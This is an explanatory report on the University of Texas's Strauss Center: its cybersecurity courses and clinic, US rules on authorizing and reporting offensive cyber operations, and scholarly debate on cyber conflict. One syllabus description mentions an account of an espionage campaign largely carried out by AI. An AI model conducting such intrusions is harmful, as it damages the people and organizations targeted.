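# The Robert Strauss Center's Programs on Cybersecurity, Cyber Conflict and Technology Law

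## The center and how it teaches cybersecurity

The Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law is a research and teaching center at the University of Texas at Austin. Robert S. Strauss, a lawyer who had served as US ambassador in Moscow, founded it in 2007. It works across the university's schools, though its cybersecurity program relies heavily on the law school. Robert Chesney, a scholar of national security law, directed the center until 2022, when he became dean of the law school. While director, he joined the first advisory committee of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. Adam Klein has directed the center since 2022. He previously chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal surveillance and counterterrorism programs.

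The Strauss Center divides its research into security and technology, regional challenges, and national security law and institutions. The divisions are loose, and the dean of the law school leads both cybersecurity and national security law. The two subjects overlap because whether a government may break into a foreign network is partly a technical question and partly a matter of statute. *Courses*, the center's list of classes it has sponsored since 2015, names Klein as the teacher of courses on surveillance law, counterterrorism law, and artificial intelligence and national security.

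The Strauss Center and the Clements Center for National Security, another research center on the same campus, set up the Intelligence Studies Project as a joint venture in 2013. In December 2025 they named Alexandra Sukalo, who teaches Russian foreign policy, to run it. The Strauss Center sponsors intelligence courses, including one on covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the US government hides its role. The centers' other joint venture is a scholarly journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, which ran an issue on cyber conflict in 2020. Its editor since 2024, Sheena Chestnut Greitens, also directs the Strauss Center's Asia program.

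The Strauss Center is responsible for its programs, courses and events, but its affiliates (the scholars, fellows and students attached to it) publish under their own names and do not speak for it. The center's news page covers both. In December 2025, it carried announcements about student awards and a summary of a *New York Times* opinion piece by Brett Freedman, a senior fellow, who argued that the TikTok deal would leave Beijing with leverage over the platform. The center did not take a position by publicizing the piece.

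### One course for lawyers and engineers

In *Hewlett's Five Questions With Bobby Chesney*, Eli Sugarman (2021) asked Chesney to explain the cybersecurity program on behalf of the Hewlett Foundation, which was helping to fund it. Chesney argued that different professions depend on one another, so policymakers should have some fluency in the technology, engineers know the basics of the law, lawyers appreciate the business considerations, and executives understand public policy. Few people have time to master all of these, but he thought courses designed from scratch for a mixed classroom could get people part of the way.

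He found it easy enough to pitch the material at the right level, but harder to decide whether the subject held together, since it runs from insurance coverage and false advertising to military operations against the Islamic State. He argued that every society has a strong interest in minimizing hostile hacking of its people, companies and government, but also wants certain institutions to hack. Police do it to investigate crimes, and intelligence agencies and armed forces do it for their own purposes. His free online textbook, *Cybersecurity Law, Policy and Institutions*, has the same two parts. Most of it covers defense: penalizing attackers, giving organizations reasons to protect themselves, and organizing the response to serious incidents. The later part covers lawful hacking by the state.

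The third version of the book, 137 pages long, went online in March 2020, and by January 2021 Chesney had counted more than 5,000 downloads. That is a good number for a law casebook, though downloads are weak evidence that anyone taught from it.

One worry is that a course open to everyone will be too shallow. Chesney said he tried to spell everything out without being simplistic. The program also lets students with a computing background skip the introductory technology class and take graduate computer science or engineering instead. It has no equivalent option for the law and policy course.

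The Hewlett Foundation awarded the center $450,000 on October 8, 2019, for a term of 24 months, according to its public record of the grant, *For Support Of An Integrated Cybersecurity Studies Program*. The center was to develop model curricula and open-access online teaching materials for professors and students, and to produce policy research that drew on the same mix of disciplines. The grant's purpose was to "continue to support" the program, so Hewlett had evidently funded it before, but the record gives no amount for any earlier or later grant to the center.

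The textbook is the clearest product of that period. The course list also grew, from three cybersecurity classes in 2017 to seven in the 2020–21 academic year. The 2017 classes were a privacy course, Chesney's introduction to law and policy, and Matt Tait's introduction to the technology. Later additions included the economics of cybersecurity, risk management and the international law of cyber conflict. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because the field was expanding quickly.

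### Fellowships, a law degree and a staged crisis

The Cyber Fellows program is meant to get graduate students to take classes outside their home department. The Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity Student Fellows* describes two stages. The center first selects students on a rolling basis and gives them mentoring, priority at speaker events, and access to research and travel funding. The fellows then try to complete at least four approved courses with a grade of 3.0 or better in each, including at least one from a technical track and one from a non-technical track. The center certifies that those who finish have completed its "Integrated Cybersecurity Studies" sequence.

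Law and policy students with no computing background usually meet the technical requirement by taking Technology of Cybersecurity, which the center designed for them. On the other track, Cybersecurity Law and Policy is compulsory. Six parts of the university, including business, computer science and the information school, list it under their own course codes, which makes possible the mixed classroom Chesney wanted. Options for the remaining courses in 2024–25 included incident response, privacy law, cryptocurrency regulation, and a seminar on propaganda and deception.

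Texas Law and the center also offer a cybersecurity concentration in the LL.M., a master's in law usually for people who already have a law degree. Students take 24 credit hours in one academic year, 12 of them in the concentration. They must take the same two core classes, Cybersecurity Law and Policy and Technology of Cybersecurity, and at least two courses from a list that includes digital forensics, the law of the intelligence community and the international law of cyber conflict. They also meet a writing requirement through either a three-credit seminar or a directed research paper of 30 to 40 pages. LL.M. students automatically become cyber fellows. The center particularly encourages applications from military lawyers, who may one day have to advise a commander on whether a cyber operation is legal.

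The center hosts a regional round of the Atlantic Council's annual Cyber 9/12 competition in Austin. The Atlantic Council is a Washington think tank. Teams of four receive a packet of realistic documents about a fictional cyber crisis, write policy recommendations, and answer questions from judges. Teams that advance get a new packet in which the crisis has worsened. The competition tests how well teams advise a government with incomplete information and limited time, and doesn't involve hands-on work to stop an attack.

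Chesney told Sugarman that the center had been sending teams to the Washington competition, and that the Austin round began because some students who wanted to go could not make the trip. According to the Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity*, the 2026 round took place on January 31 and February 1, and the next is scheduled for January 30–31, 2027.

When Sugarman asked where the program's students ended up, Chesney said it was "too soon to say", since many of the first students were still enrolled. He offered one anecdote about a policy student who played a key role in a diplomatic effort on cybersecurity during a summer at a US embassy. The center's descriptions of the fellowship still include no count of fellows, completions or later jobs, though a tally would be informative after this many years.

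### The Texas Cybersecurity Clinic

The clinic is the most hands-on part of the program. A cybersecurity clinic is a university course in which supervised students give free security help to organizations that cannot afford it. Axios' *Google invests $20M in cybersecurity clinics* (2023) credits the University of California, Berkeley, with leading the way in 2018, with Indiana University and MIT among those that followed. The Austin clinic took its first class in fall 2023, under Francesca Lockhart of the Strauss Center. That October the Strauss Center (2023) announced a $500,000 grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, along with volunteer mentors, security keys, and scholarships for the company's cybersecurity certificate.

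The clinic had 19 students in its first semester, according to *Applied Cybersecurity Community Clinic* (Lockhart, 2024), a presentation to Texas regional councils. In spring 2024 it served five clients (two small businesses, two city governments and a faith-based nonprofit) and took in 18 new students. It planned for six clients and up to 32 new students that fall. The Strauss Center's *Texas Cyber Clinic* now lists seven to ten clients a semester, with three or four students on each, which works out to 21 to 40 students at a time.

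Students need no background in cybersecurity. They spend the first semester in a classroom. In the second week of the spring 2026 syllabus, *Applied Cybersecurity Foundations Course* (Garza, 2026), students choose a real attack on the city of Abilene, a regional water utility or an East Texas hospital system, and work out who did it, how they got in and what would have stopped them. The class then moves quickly through passwords and logins, software patching, encryption, network security and cloud services, spending about one session on each. One class covers AI, and its readings include Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. After an open-book midterm, students draft a security policy for a fictional nonprofit.

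In the final project, students rehearse the work of the second semester. Working in groups, they receive a profile of the fictional City of Dry Creek, question its "officials", and produce a ranked list of risks with a remedy and an estimated cost for each. They must also name who at the city would maintain each remedy in the long run.

A real engagement follows much the same steps, with higher stakes. *Applied Cybersecurity Clinic Practicum* (Lockhart, 2024), the fall 2024 syllabus, sets out the schedule. In the last week of August, each team read its client's answers to a questionnaire and arranged a first meeting, at the client's office where possible. A short report on that meeting was due on September 8. The team then assessed the client's risks and negotiated a project plan, which the client had to approve by September 29. The team carried out the plan in October and November. Depending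 on the client, the work could include setting up access controls, installing monitoring software, writing an incident plan or training staff. A draft final report was due on December 6, Lockhart returned comments by December 9, and the client received the final version the next day.

Lockhart told students to expect six to nine hours of work a week. She met the teams regularly over Zoom, and industry mentors advised them. The client and the mentors each determined 10 percent of a student's grade through a survey, and teammates determined another 10 percent. Students could use chatbots to brainstorm or outline a draft policy, but could not enter sensitive or identifying information about the client.

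In November 2025 practicum students also took part in a mock audit of a school district with the university's Regional Security Operations Center (UT-RSOC). UT-RSOC is a state-funded unit whose professional staff and students monitor the networks of Texas public bodies and help when something goes wrong. The exercise was modeled on TX-RAMP, which UT Southwestern's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program (TX-RAMP)* describes as a state program for checking that cloud services used by Texas agencies meet baseline security standards. Because a school district is not a cloud vendor, the exercise was presumably meant as practice for both sides rather than certification. UT-RSOC's *Past Events* lists the assessment as running from November 6 to 20, in a lunchtime slot. That is long enough to learn what an auditor asks for, but probably too short to fix much of what an audit finds. The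 center reported the assessment in December.

### Upkeep, scale and proof

The argument for clinics is that their clients start with so little that even modest work by beginners could plausibly do a lot of good. A town with no security staff may have no list of its own computers and no plan for a ransomware attack. One client said, in a testimonial the center publishes, that improving security was something the organization had "put off regularly over the last 5 years". Students get experience that employers want and that a lecture course cannot provide. One student credited the clinic with a major role in landing a job in the field.

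The students' work may not last once the team has gone in January. The 2024 calendar left about ten weeks, including a holiday week, between the approved plan and the draft final report, and the clinic plainly knows this is short. According to its flyer, the Strauss Center's *Texas Cybersecurity Clinic*, students train the client's staff and leave documentation for maintaining whatever they install. The final report can include a timeline for further improvements and instructions for requesting more help. But the clinic prefers clients with "little to no" security program, and the work is more likely to lapse at such organizations because they are the least likely to have someone who will keep an inventory current or notice that a monitoring tool has stopped working.

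UT-RSOC is a partial answer for public bodies. It offers free, year-round monitoring and incident response to more than 3,100 eligible entities, including school districts, cities, counties and some utilities. A clinic team arguably helps a small city more by getting it enrolled there than by leaving it with written policies. Small businesses and nonprofits are not eligible.

Texas Cyber Command's *Agency Strategic Plan* (2026) traces the new state agency to House Bill 150, which the legislature passed to give Texas a body for preventing and responding to cyber threats. The Strauss Center has brought together people involved in this effort at roundtables co-hosted with the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and a security company, ON2IT. An early half-day session drew more than 30 participants, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *State, Fed Cyber Leaders Discuss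 Resilience*, to discuss how the command would divide work with the state's existing technology department. In August 2026, the Strauss Center (2026) reported on another roundtable, where state legislators and leaders of the command discussed extending shared services to smaller public entities, coordinating better during incidents, training more people, and how AI is changing the threats.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Building Texas Cyber Resilience*, which introduces the report from the meeting, concludes that organizations no longer need convincing that the threat is real but lack people, resources and support. The clinic's own rationale is similar. Shared services would address the upkeep problem more directly than any one-semester project can, but it is too early to know whether the state will act on the roundtable's recommendations.

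Scale is a harder limit. If the clinic took ten clients every semester, it would reach 20 organizations a year and need about 150 years to reach just the public bodies eligible for UT-RSOC. The Austin clinic belongs to the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, a network that aims to have a clinic in every US state by 2030, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics* (2024). Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports network totals of 56 clinics, 713 organizations and 2,238 students for 2025. The average clinic therefore helped about 13 organizations and trained 40 students, which suggests that Austin's is fairly typical in size.

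Google's figures are of the same kind. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports $36 million in funding for 35 US clinics and more than 1,250 organizations supported. Dividing the funding by the number of organizations gives a little under $29,000 each. That overstates the price of the help, since the money also pays for educating students and some of it may be unspent, but the amount is still large enough to justify asking what the organizations got.

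Nobody outside the clinics and their funders appears to have measured that yet. The consortium's summary says that clinics "reduce exposure to cyber threats" but supports the claim only with counts of activity. CISA includes the Austin clinic in a directory of volunteer services, and CISA's *Texas Cybersecurity Clinic* states that the agency does not attest to the program's effectiveness. This disclaimer is standard and does not count against the clinic, but it means the listing is not an outside endorsement. The client surveys come closest to independent evidence, but they grade individual students at the end of the semester, when goodwill is high and the students' work has not had time to fail.

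A better test would not be very expensive. Someone could check a year later which of the recommended protections each client still had running, and ideally compare the clients with similar organizations that had applied but not received a team. Counting attacks would be less useful with so few clients, because most small organizations have no serious incident in a given year, whether or not students have visited.

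## Who may order an offensive cyber operation

Much of Chesney's scholarship concerns offensive cyber operations, which are actions through computer networks to disrupt, damage or manipulate someone else's systems or data. He focuses especially on who in the US government may order them. If a secret operation counts as covert action, the president must approve it personally and tell the intelligence committees of Congress. If it counts as a traditional military activity, the secretary of defense can approve it, and the committees that oversee the armed forces usually hear about it afterwards. Lawyers call the two systems Title 50 and Title 10, after the parts of the US Code that mainly govern intelligence and the armed forces.

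The terms "Title 10 authority" and "Title 50 authority" are less precise than they sound. Wall (2012) describes a law school panel whose members were asked what each meant. A former head of the Navy talked about the line between covert and overt, while a former CIA lawyer talked about the separate roles of soldiers and spies.

### The covert-action statute

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. The definition covers every department, not only the CIA. It excludes several kinds of activity, including "traditional diplomatic or military activities" and those whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

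If an operation still counts as covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The document recording this determination, called a finding, must name each agency that will take a significant part. It cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the president may decide first, as long as someone records the decision at the time and a written finding follows within 48 hours. No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding.

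The president must normally report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

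Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, traces the finding to a 1974 law meant to stop presidents from claiming they had not known about an operation. Because a president who has to sign has a reason to screen out bad ideas, administrations built a vetting process in which other departments, such as State, can object. Chesney accepts that this process is slower and may block some good but risky proposals, but thinks the tradeoff is reasonable when a mistake could lead to war.

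### Soldiers and spies doing the same work

After the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, CIA director Leon Panetta said on television that it had been a Title 50 operation under his command, although Navy SEALs had carried it out. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) treats the raid as one step in a long convergence of military and intelligence work. Chesney published the paper before he became the center's director.

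He starts the story well before September 11. When the military planned to rescue American hostages in Tehran in 1980, the CIA could not supply the intelligence and secret logistical help it needed, and special operations officers concluded that nobody else in the government could either. The military then tried to develop these abilities itself. After 2001, the CIA began using lethal force on a large scale, the military's special operations command expanded, and the two ran joint missions. Cyberspace became a new area of operations for both.

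Chesney argues that the accountability rules depend on sorting operations into collection, covert action and military activity, and that convergence makes the sorting unreliable. In his example, an unacknowledged military operation connected to an ongoing war needed no approval from the president or the secretary, even if it took place in another country far from the battlefield. Some very sensitive operations, including killings in a state that had not consented, could therefore go ahead without high-level approval or notice to Congress.

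Cyber operations are especially hard to classify by type or location. The same hidden access to a network can be used for both spying and sabotage. Chesney cites a 2010 *Washington Post* report that the CIA regarded certain online attacks as covert action, and therefore its own responsibility, while the military regarded them as part of its counterterrorism mission. A draft Justice Department opinion left open whether such attacks outside war zones were covert action.

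Competition between congressional committees over jurisdiction is also part of the problem. In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee tried to extend its oversight to some clandestine military operations, and the Pentagon and both armed services committees defeated the attempt. Chesney wanted to revive the idea but send the notices to the armed services committees, which made it easier for those committees to accept. He also proposed that the president, or at least the secretary of defense, approve every unacknowledged military operation outside a combat zone.

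He recommended that Congress confirm the military's authority to attack computer networks when acting defensively or under an existing authorization to use force. In return, the armed services committees would get timely notice of operations likely to have significant consequences outside a theater of combat. Congress later adopted something close to this, though not necessarily because of the article.

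### How Congress settled the label

Government lawyers disagreed about what "traditional" meant. Some asked whether a cyber operation resembled what armed forces had long done. Others relied on an agreement between Congress and the first Bush administration, under which an operation counted as traditional if service members commanded it and carried it out, and if hostilities were under way or planning for them had been approved. Neither test was clear about how to classify a secret operation against a rival in peacetime.

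Congress first tried to fix this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012. According to Chesney, the negotiators' report made the intention fairly clear but the statute did not, and the dispute continued. By 2018 the negotiators were complaining that the Pentagon could propose only operations it was willing to conduct openly, from infrastructure that others could trace to it, and that the executive branch had "squandered years" in deliberation.

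The act for fiscal 2019 was much more explicit. Under *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* in the U.S. Code, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for purposes of the covert-action statute. "Clandestine" ordinarily means only that an operation is meant to go unnoticed, but Congress defined it here to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge, which were the ones in dispute.

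The president or the secretary must authorize the operation, and it must fit one of several listed purposes, such as defending against malicious cyber activity. Chesney noticed that this list adds almost no restriction. One of the qualifying cases is an operation carried out "as directed by the President or the Secretary", and the definition already requires one of them to authorize it. In practice, a secret cyber operation is exempt if it is military and one of those two people has approved it.

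To decide whether the president needs Congress's permission for an operation, executive branch lawyers have generally asked whether it amounts to "war", giving great weight to whether American troops face sustained danger. A cyber operation on its own rarely endangers troops, so it is unlikely to count as war under this test. The executive branch has read "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution of 1973 in much the same way, so the operation would not start the resolution's 60-day deadline for withdrawing forces either. Chesney warns that this reasoning is growing dated, because technology lets a government coerce others without putting its soldiers at risk.

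Congress also explicitly authorized some operations. The fiscal 2019 act covers responses to campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A December 2022 provision covers responses to campaigns by any foreign power against the US government or critical infrastructure, and a December 2023 provision covers operations against Mexican trafficking organizations.

Congress was also writing separate notice rules for military cyber operations. Chesney recounts that it began requiring quarterly briefings in 2013 and 48-hour notices in 2017, both before it settled the label. It added the 15-day notices and an annual report in 2019. In the table below, "defense committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

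| What triggers the notice | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| A "sensitive" military cyber operation | Defense committees | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
| Use of a cyber weapon that has passed legal review | Defense committees | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
| The president delegates authority over cyber operations to the secretary, or the secretary approves an operational concept under it | Armed services committees | In writing, within 15 days |
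| Any military cyber operation | Defense committees | At a quarterly briefing |
| A named operation with cyber effects, unless Congress has already had notice | Defense committees | In an annual report, by March 1 |
| A covert action | Intelligence committees | In writing, before it begins, with the exceptions described above |

The Government Publishing Office certified this text of the military sections in August 2025 and of the covert-action section in April 2026. Congress often changes the military rules through the annual defense act.

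The U.S. Code defines "sensitive" narrowly, and Congress rewrote the definition in 2021. The operation must be intended to have a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which US forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also be rated medium or high on at least one listed risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway.

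### A server used to interfere in an election

Suppose a Russian organization is using a server in Russia to spread false voting instructions before a US election. The United States is not fighting Russia, but US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, secretly disables the server. Cyber Command did something similar during the 2018 midterms, when it disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation.

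The clearest authority is section 1642 of the fiscal 2019 act. The "National Command Authority", meaning the president and the secretary of defense or their authorized deputies, must first determine that Russia is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the US government or people in cyberspace. Under the section, these attacks expressly include attempts to influence American elections. The National Command Authority may then authorize the secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace. If the organization worked for a country not named in the section, the government would probably rely on the president's constitutional powers instead.

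The president or the secretary has approved this secret military operation, so it is a traditional military activity. It needs no finding, and nobody has to tell the intelligence committees before it starts. The operation is probably sensitive, since Russia could well detect it or retaliate, and the secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. But the military rates those risks itself, and if it rated them all low, the committees might not hear of the operation until the next quarterly briefing. It is also debatable whether disabling a private company's server is an action "against" Russia, though the statute counts a country's proxy forces.

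Someone also had to break into the server, perhaps months earlier. If the main purpose of the break-in was to gather intelligence, it was not covert action either, but for a different reason, and the intelligence committees' ordinary oversight of collection could apply. If it was military preparation, Congress may receive less notice. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that the notification law would not change oversight of some preparatory cyber operations. The 2021 definition does not clearly fix this, because an operation that only secures access for later use may not yet be intended to produce a "cyber effect".

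If the CIA disabled the same server under the same circumstances, the military exemption would no longer apply. Assuming that disabling the server counts as influencing conditions abroad, the president would have to issue a finding, and the intelligence committees would normally have to receive it before the operation began. The 48-hour notice to the defense committees would not be required, because that rule excludes covert action. The bin Laden raid suggests that using military technicians would not necessarily change these requirements if the CIA remained in charge, though the finding would have to name the Defense Department if its role were significant.

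The CIA's lawyers would also have to consider that the statute forbids covert action intended to influence US political processes, public opinion or media. Stopping a foreign operator is presumably allowed, but a plan that also tried to change what American voters read would face serious legal problems, even if it did the same damage to the server and carried the same risk of Russian retaliation.

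### How strict the process should be

The case for military authority rests mainly on speed. A target can replace a server or close a security hole in an afternoon, so an opportunity may be gone before several departments have agreed to act. In the introduction to his article, Wall (2011) argued that the secretary of defense holds authority under both titles and is best placed to lead operations against external cyber threats. In his view, an operation under military command is a military operation, and Congress should update its oversight accordingly. The executive branch moved in the same direction in 2018 with a presidential order, NSPM-13. The order gave the secretary key authorities for time-sensitive cyber operations, according to an event notice, *NSPM-13 and the Future of Cyber Warfare* (2022).

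The need for speed is a weaker argument against the finding itself, since the president can decide at once and the paperwork can follow within 48 hours. The delay comes mostly from vetting. Some vetting can happen early, because an operation often depends on access that the military must establish well in advance. Still, the 2018 negotiators had heard about real delays, and a process that works for a few large covert programs may not work for many small operations, which become more common if Cyber Command pursues persistent engagement, its policy of contesting rivals continuously.

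Critics of the exemption worry about large operations because the secretary can approve an unacknowledged attack on a nuclear-armed rival's systems without a written finding, and Congress may learn of it only once the consequences have begun. Chesney supports the 2018 change but concedes that the secretary's approval does not necessarily give the White House the same personal stake as a written finding would, or involve people from outside the military. No US statute specific to cyber operations forbids planting malware in another country's power grid, so much depends on the judgment of whoever approves the plan. The 48-hour rule also does not apply to operations against a country with which the United States is in acknowledged hostilities, which is arguably when escalation matters most.

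The military's defenders can fairly reply that the armed forces have a chain of command and legal reviews, and that the committees they notify also control their money. The covert-action process has loopholes too, since a president can restrict a finding to eight members of Congress or delay telling any member.

Chesney argued in 2012 that accountability should be "commensurate with the risks" and should differ little between the military and the CIA outside combat zones. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes that the two kinds of activity can look alike but carry different notice requirements. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) calls the conventional way of sorting operations outdated, partly because military personnel often support Title 50 activities. On this view, an operation's category would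 hardly matter if the rules for both were equally strict.

That is the most convincing of the three positions, but the two routes are not equally strict now. The most important difference is probably when Congress is notified. Members who learn of an operation beforehand can try to talk the president out of it, but if they learn of it afterward, they can only try to influence the next one. Congress could narrow the gap without changing any labels by requiring advance notice of the riskiest military operations, except in emergencies.

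Better evidence could change this assessment. Those who argue from speed need approval times from before and after August 2018, and a count of the opportunities lost to slow approval. The critics need to know how many high-risk operations the secretary approved without White House involvement, and how often operations rated low-risk went badly. To judge whether the two systems are equally strict in practice, someone would have to compare how often each system's committees questioned, changed or stopped an operation.

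Almost all of this is classified, and the secretary chooses the classification level of the annual report. The public has only the statutes, the negotiators' complaints and a handful of disclosed operations, which probably overrepresent successes. In 2019, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian assets after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. Chesney thinks this helped to calm a crisis in which the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes, but one such case is weak evidence about the operations that remain secret. The government could publish the number of notices and the typical approval time each year without identifying any targets.

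### Getting officials to talk

Chesney wrote in 2020 that judging the notice rules would require extensive interviews with the people who work with those rules. The center has had some success getting intelligence officials to talk. According to *Inside NSA*, from the legal site Lawfare, the first venture of the center's Intelligence Studies Project was a visit by scholars in September 2013 to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The visit came a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the agency's surveillance. Lawfare's editor, Benjamin Wittes, then suggested that the agency let him and Chesney come back with microphones.

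The agency agreed, somewhat to the surprise of Wittes and Chesney. *Inside NSA, Part I* (Wittes and Chesney 2013) explains that in December 2013 they recorded interviews with Rajesh De, the general counsel; John DeLong, the compliance director; Lonny Anderson, the technology chief; Anne Neuberger, who managed relations with companies; and Fran Fleisch, the acting deputy director. The discussions with scholars were a project of the Strauss and Clements centers, while the interviews ran as episodes of Lawfare's podcast. The interviews were unclassified and only lightly edited, so they are useful for learning how the agency's leaders saw their work, but the interviewers could not check those accounts against secret records.

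The project's conference in Austin the following April brought together current and former NSA officials and some of their critics. *The National Security Agency at the Crossroads* (Wittes and Chesney, 2014) lists sessions on surveillance, the press, compliance and reform, but none on offensive cyber operations. That October, the Strauss Center's *Intelligence Reform and Counterterrorism after a Decade* (2014) opened with William McRaven, who had led the military's special operations command during the bin Laden raid. Its first sessions were about the office of the director of national intelligence.

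Later events touched on parts of the subject. *Emerging Threats, Technology Challenges, and Institutional Change* (Carlin, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) is a podcast of a panel that Chesney moderated at the project's 2019 symposium. In 2022 the center hosted two CIA privacy officials for a talk on how the agency protects Americans' rights, including during covert action (University of Texas School of Law, *The CIA and Your Rights*, 2022). The center also co-sponsors a prize for national security law scholarship, and the 2024 award went to Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia for an article on delegating national security powers.

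The argument about speed came up again in March 2026, this time about conventional force, when the two centers and the project held a panel on striking Iran's leadership. Klein was one of the speakers. The Clements Center's *Looking back on “Striking the Ayatollah”* reports that the panelists thought modern crises push presidents to act quickly, with little room for traditional deliberation.

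## Whether cyber conflict is closer to spying or to war

International relations scholars have a debate similar to the one over Title 10 and Title 50. Most hostile activity online kills nobody and breaks very little, so "war" describes it badly, but scholars disagree about what to call it instead. Chesney and Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, guest-edited a fall 2020 special issue of the *Texas National Security Review* on cyber competition that addressed the question.

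Besides co-sponsoring the journal, the center organized a workshop on whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. In *Policy Roundtable*, by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, six contributors from other institutions split almost evenly on that question. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict and Competition*, their introduction to the issue, Chesney and Smeets (2020) thanked the Hewlett Foundation for money that came through the University of Texas.

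Chesney and Smeets continued the debate in *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive*, a book they edited for Georgetown University Press. They had left the question open in 2020, but in the book they argue that treating cyber competition as an intelligence contest improves both analysis and strategy. The book is not a Strauss Center publication.

### Cyber conflict as spying

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, set out the position after a year as a visiting scholar at the NSA and Cyber Command. A military contest tests physical power, usually in the open. An intelligence contest is a secret struggle for better information, with no clear end. In his roundtable essay, Joshua Rovner gives it five elements:

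1. Rivals collect information about each other's capabilities and intentions.
2. They exploit it for practical gain, for example by copying a stolen weapon design.
3. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances.
4. They sabotage each other's intelligence capabilities.
5. They position assets in advance so that they can collect information if a conflict starts.

In 2019, Rovner described the fourth element more broadly, as sabotaging an adversary's "capabilities" in general. The difference matters for attacks on a power grid, because a grid is not an intelligence capability.

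In his contribution, Jon Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, defines intelligence as "secret statecraft" and argues that nearly every cyber operation depends on deception. Malware is disguised as trustworthy software, and even a crude flood of traffic works by imitating legitimate requests. Lindsay admits that he uses "intelligence" and "deception" very broadly, which makes his argument hard to disprove. He also suspects that Cyber Command describes its work in military terms partly because, as a young organization, it wants money and independence. He compares its doctrine to strategic bombing, which helped the US Air Force justify itself as a separate service.

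### Small gains that add up

Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati base their argument on the technology. Because networks are interconnected, states are in constant contact with their rivals. The networks have many vulnerabilities but are also resilient, so a state can exploit them repeatedly without bringing the whole system down. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that states should keep the initiative, because a state that waits for an attack falls behind.

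Fischerkeller and Harknett describe the typical move as a "cyber fait accompli", in which the attacker takes something limited and keeps it because the victim does not notice, or cannot or will not respond. One stolen blueprint changes little, but a campaign of thousands of thefts might shift the balance of power without anyone making a threat. The two accept that this competition includes spying but think the term is too narrow to describe all of it. Cyber Command adopted a matching doctrine, persistent engagement, in 2018.

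Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, reaches a similar conclusion from history. Secrecy used to keep covert operations small because every extra participant could expose them, whereas Russia's Internet Research Agency could reach millions of Americans. Warner also cites the 2018 exemption from the covert-action rules as evidence that Congress agrees. This evidence is weak because Congress was settling a question of oversight, and could have done so whether it thought these operations were closer to spying or to war.

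Nina Kollars of the Naval War College doubts that either side of the debate focuses on the right actors. She argues that companies, hackers and leakers hold much of the data and many of the tools, so theories about states describe a small part of the competition. In 2016, for example, three American students built malware to knock rival *Minecraft* servers offline, and other people then reused it in one of the most disruptive internet attacks up to that time.

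### Three disagreements and the record

Both camps expect states to keep most cyber activity below the level of war, so the absence of a cyber war does not favor either one. They disagree more about whether effects accumulate. If Rovner and Lindsay are right, gains should stay limited, because each well-defended target takes separate effort to deceive and stolen information is hard to use. Rovner points out that China had mixed results in turning stolen secrets into military strength.

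North Korea is the best counterexample, with evidence that attackers' gains can accumulate. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a UN panel's 2019 estimate that the country had raised $2 billion for its weapons programs through cyber theft and related fraud. Stolen money is useful without interpretation, and it weakened the sanctions meant to stop those programs.

The evidence that the effects of American disruption accumulate is much weaker. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) find no obvious reduction in hostile activity eight years after the doctrine began. They write that Cyber Command's statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that backed down. Hostile activity might have been worse without the command, and as Rovner warned in 2020, the number of serious attacks can rise simply because the internet is growing.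 But the doctrine's supporters have never said what result would count as failure, though Healey asked them to in 2018.

Rovner expects rival services to restrain themselves through tacit rules, as Soviet and American spies did when they left each other's families alone. He thinks threats rarely stop spying, though they may prevent major attacks on critical infrastructure. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect "agreed competition", in which both sides learn the limits through repeated clashes. Healey and Snyder reply that the rivals do not understand the contest in the same way. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he took the Panama Papers and the Olympic doping scandal for American operations. He would therefore have weighed any signal the United States meant to send alongside others it never intended.

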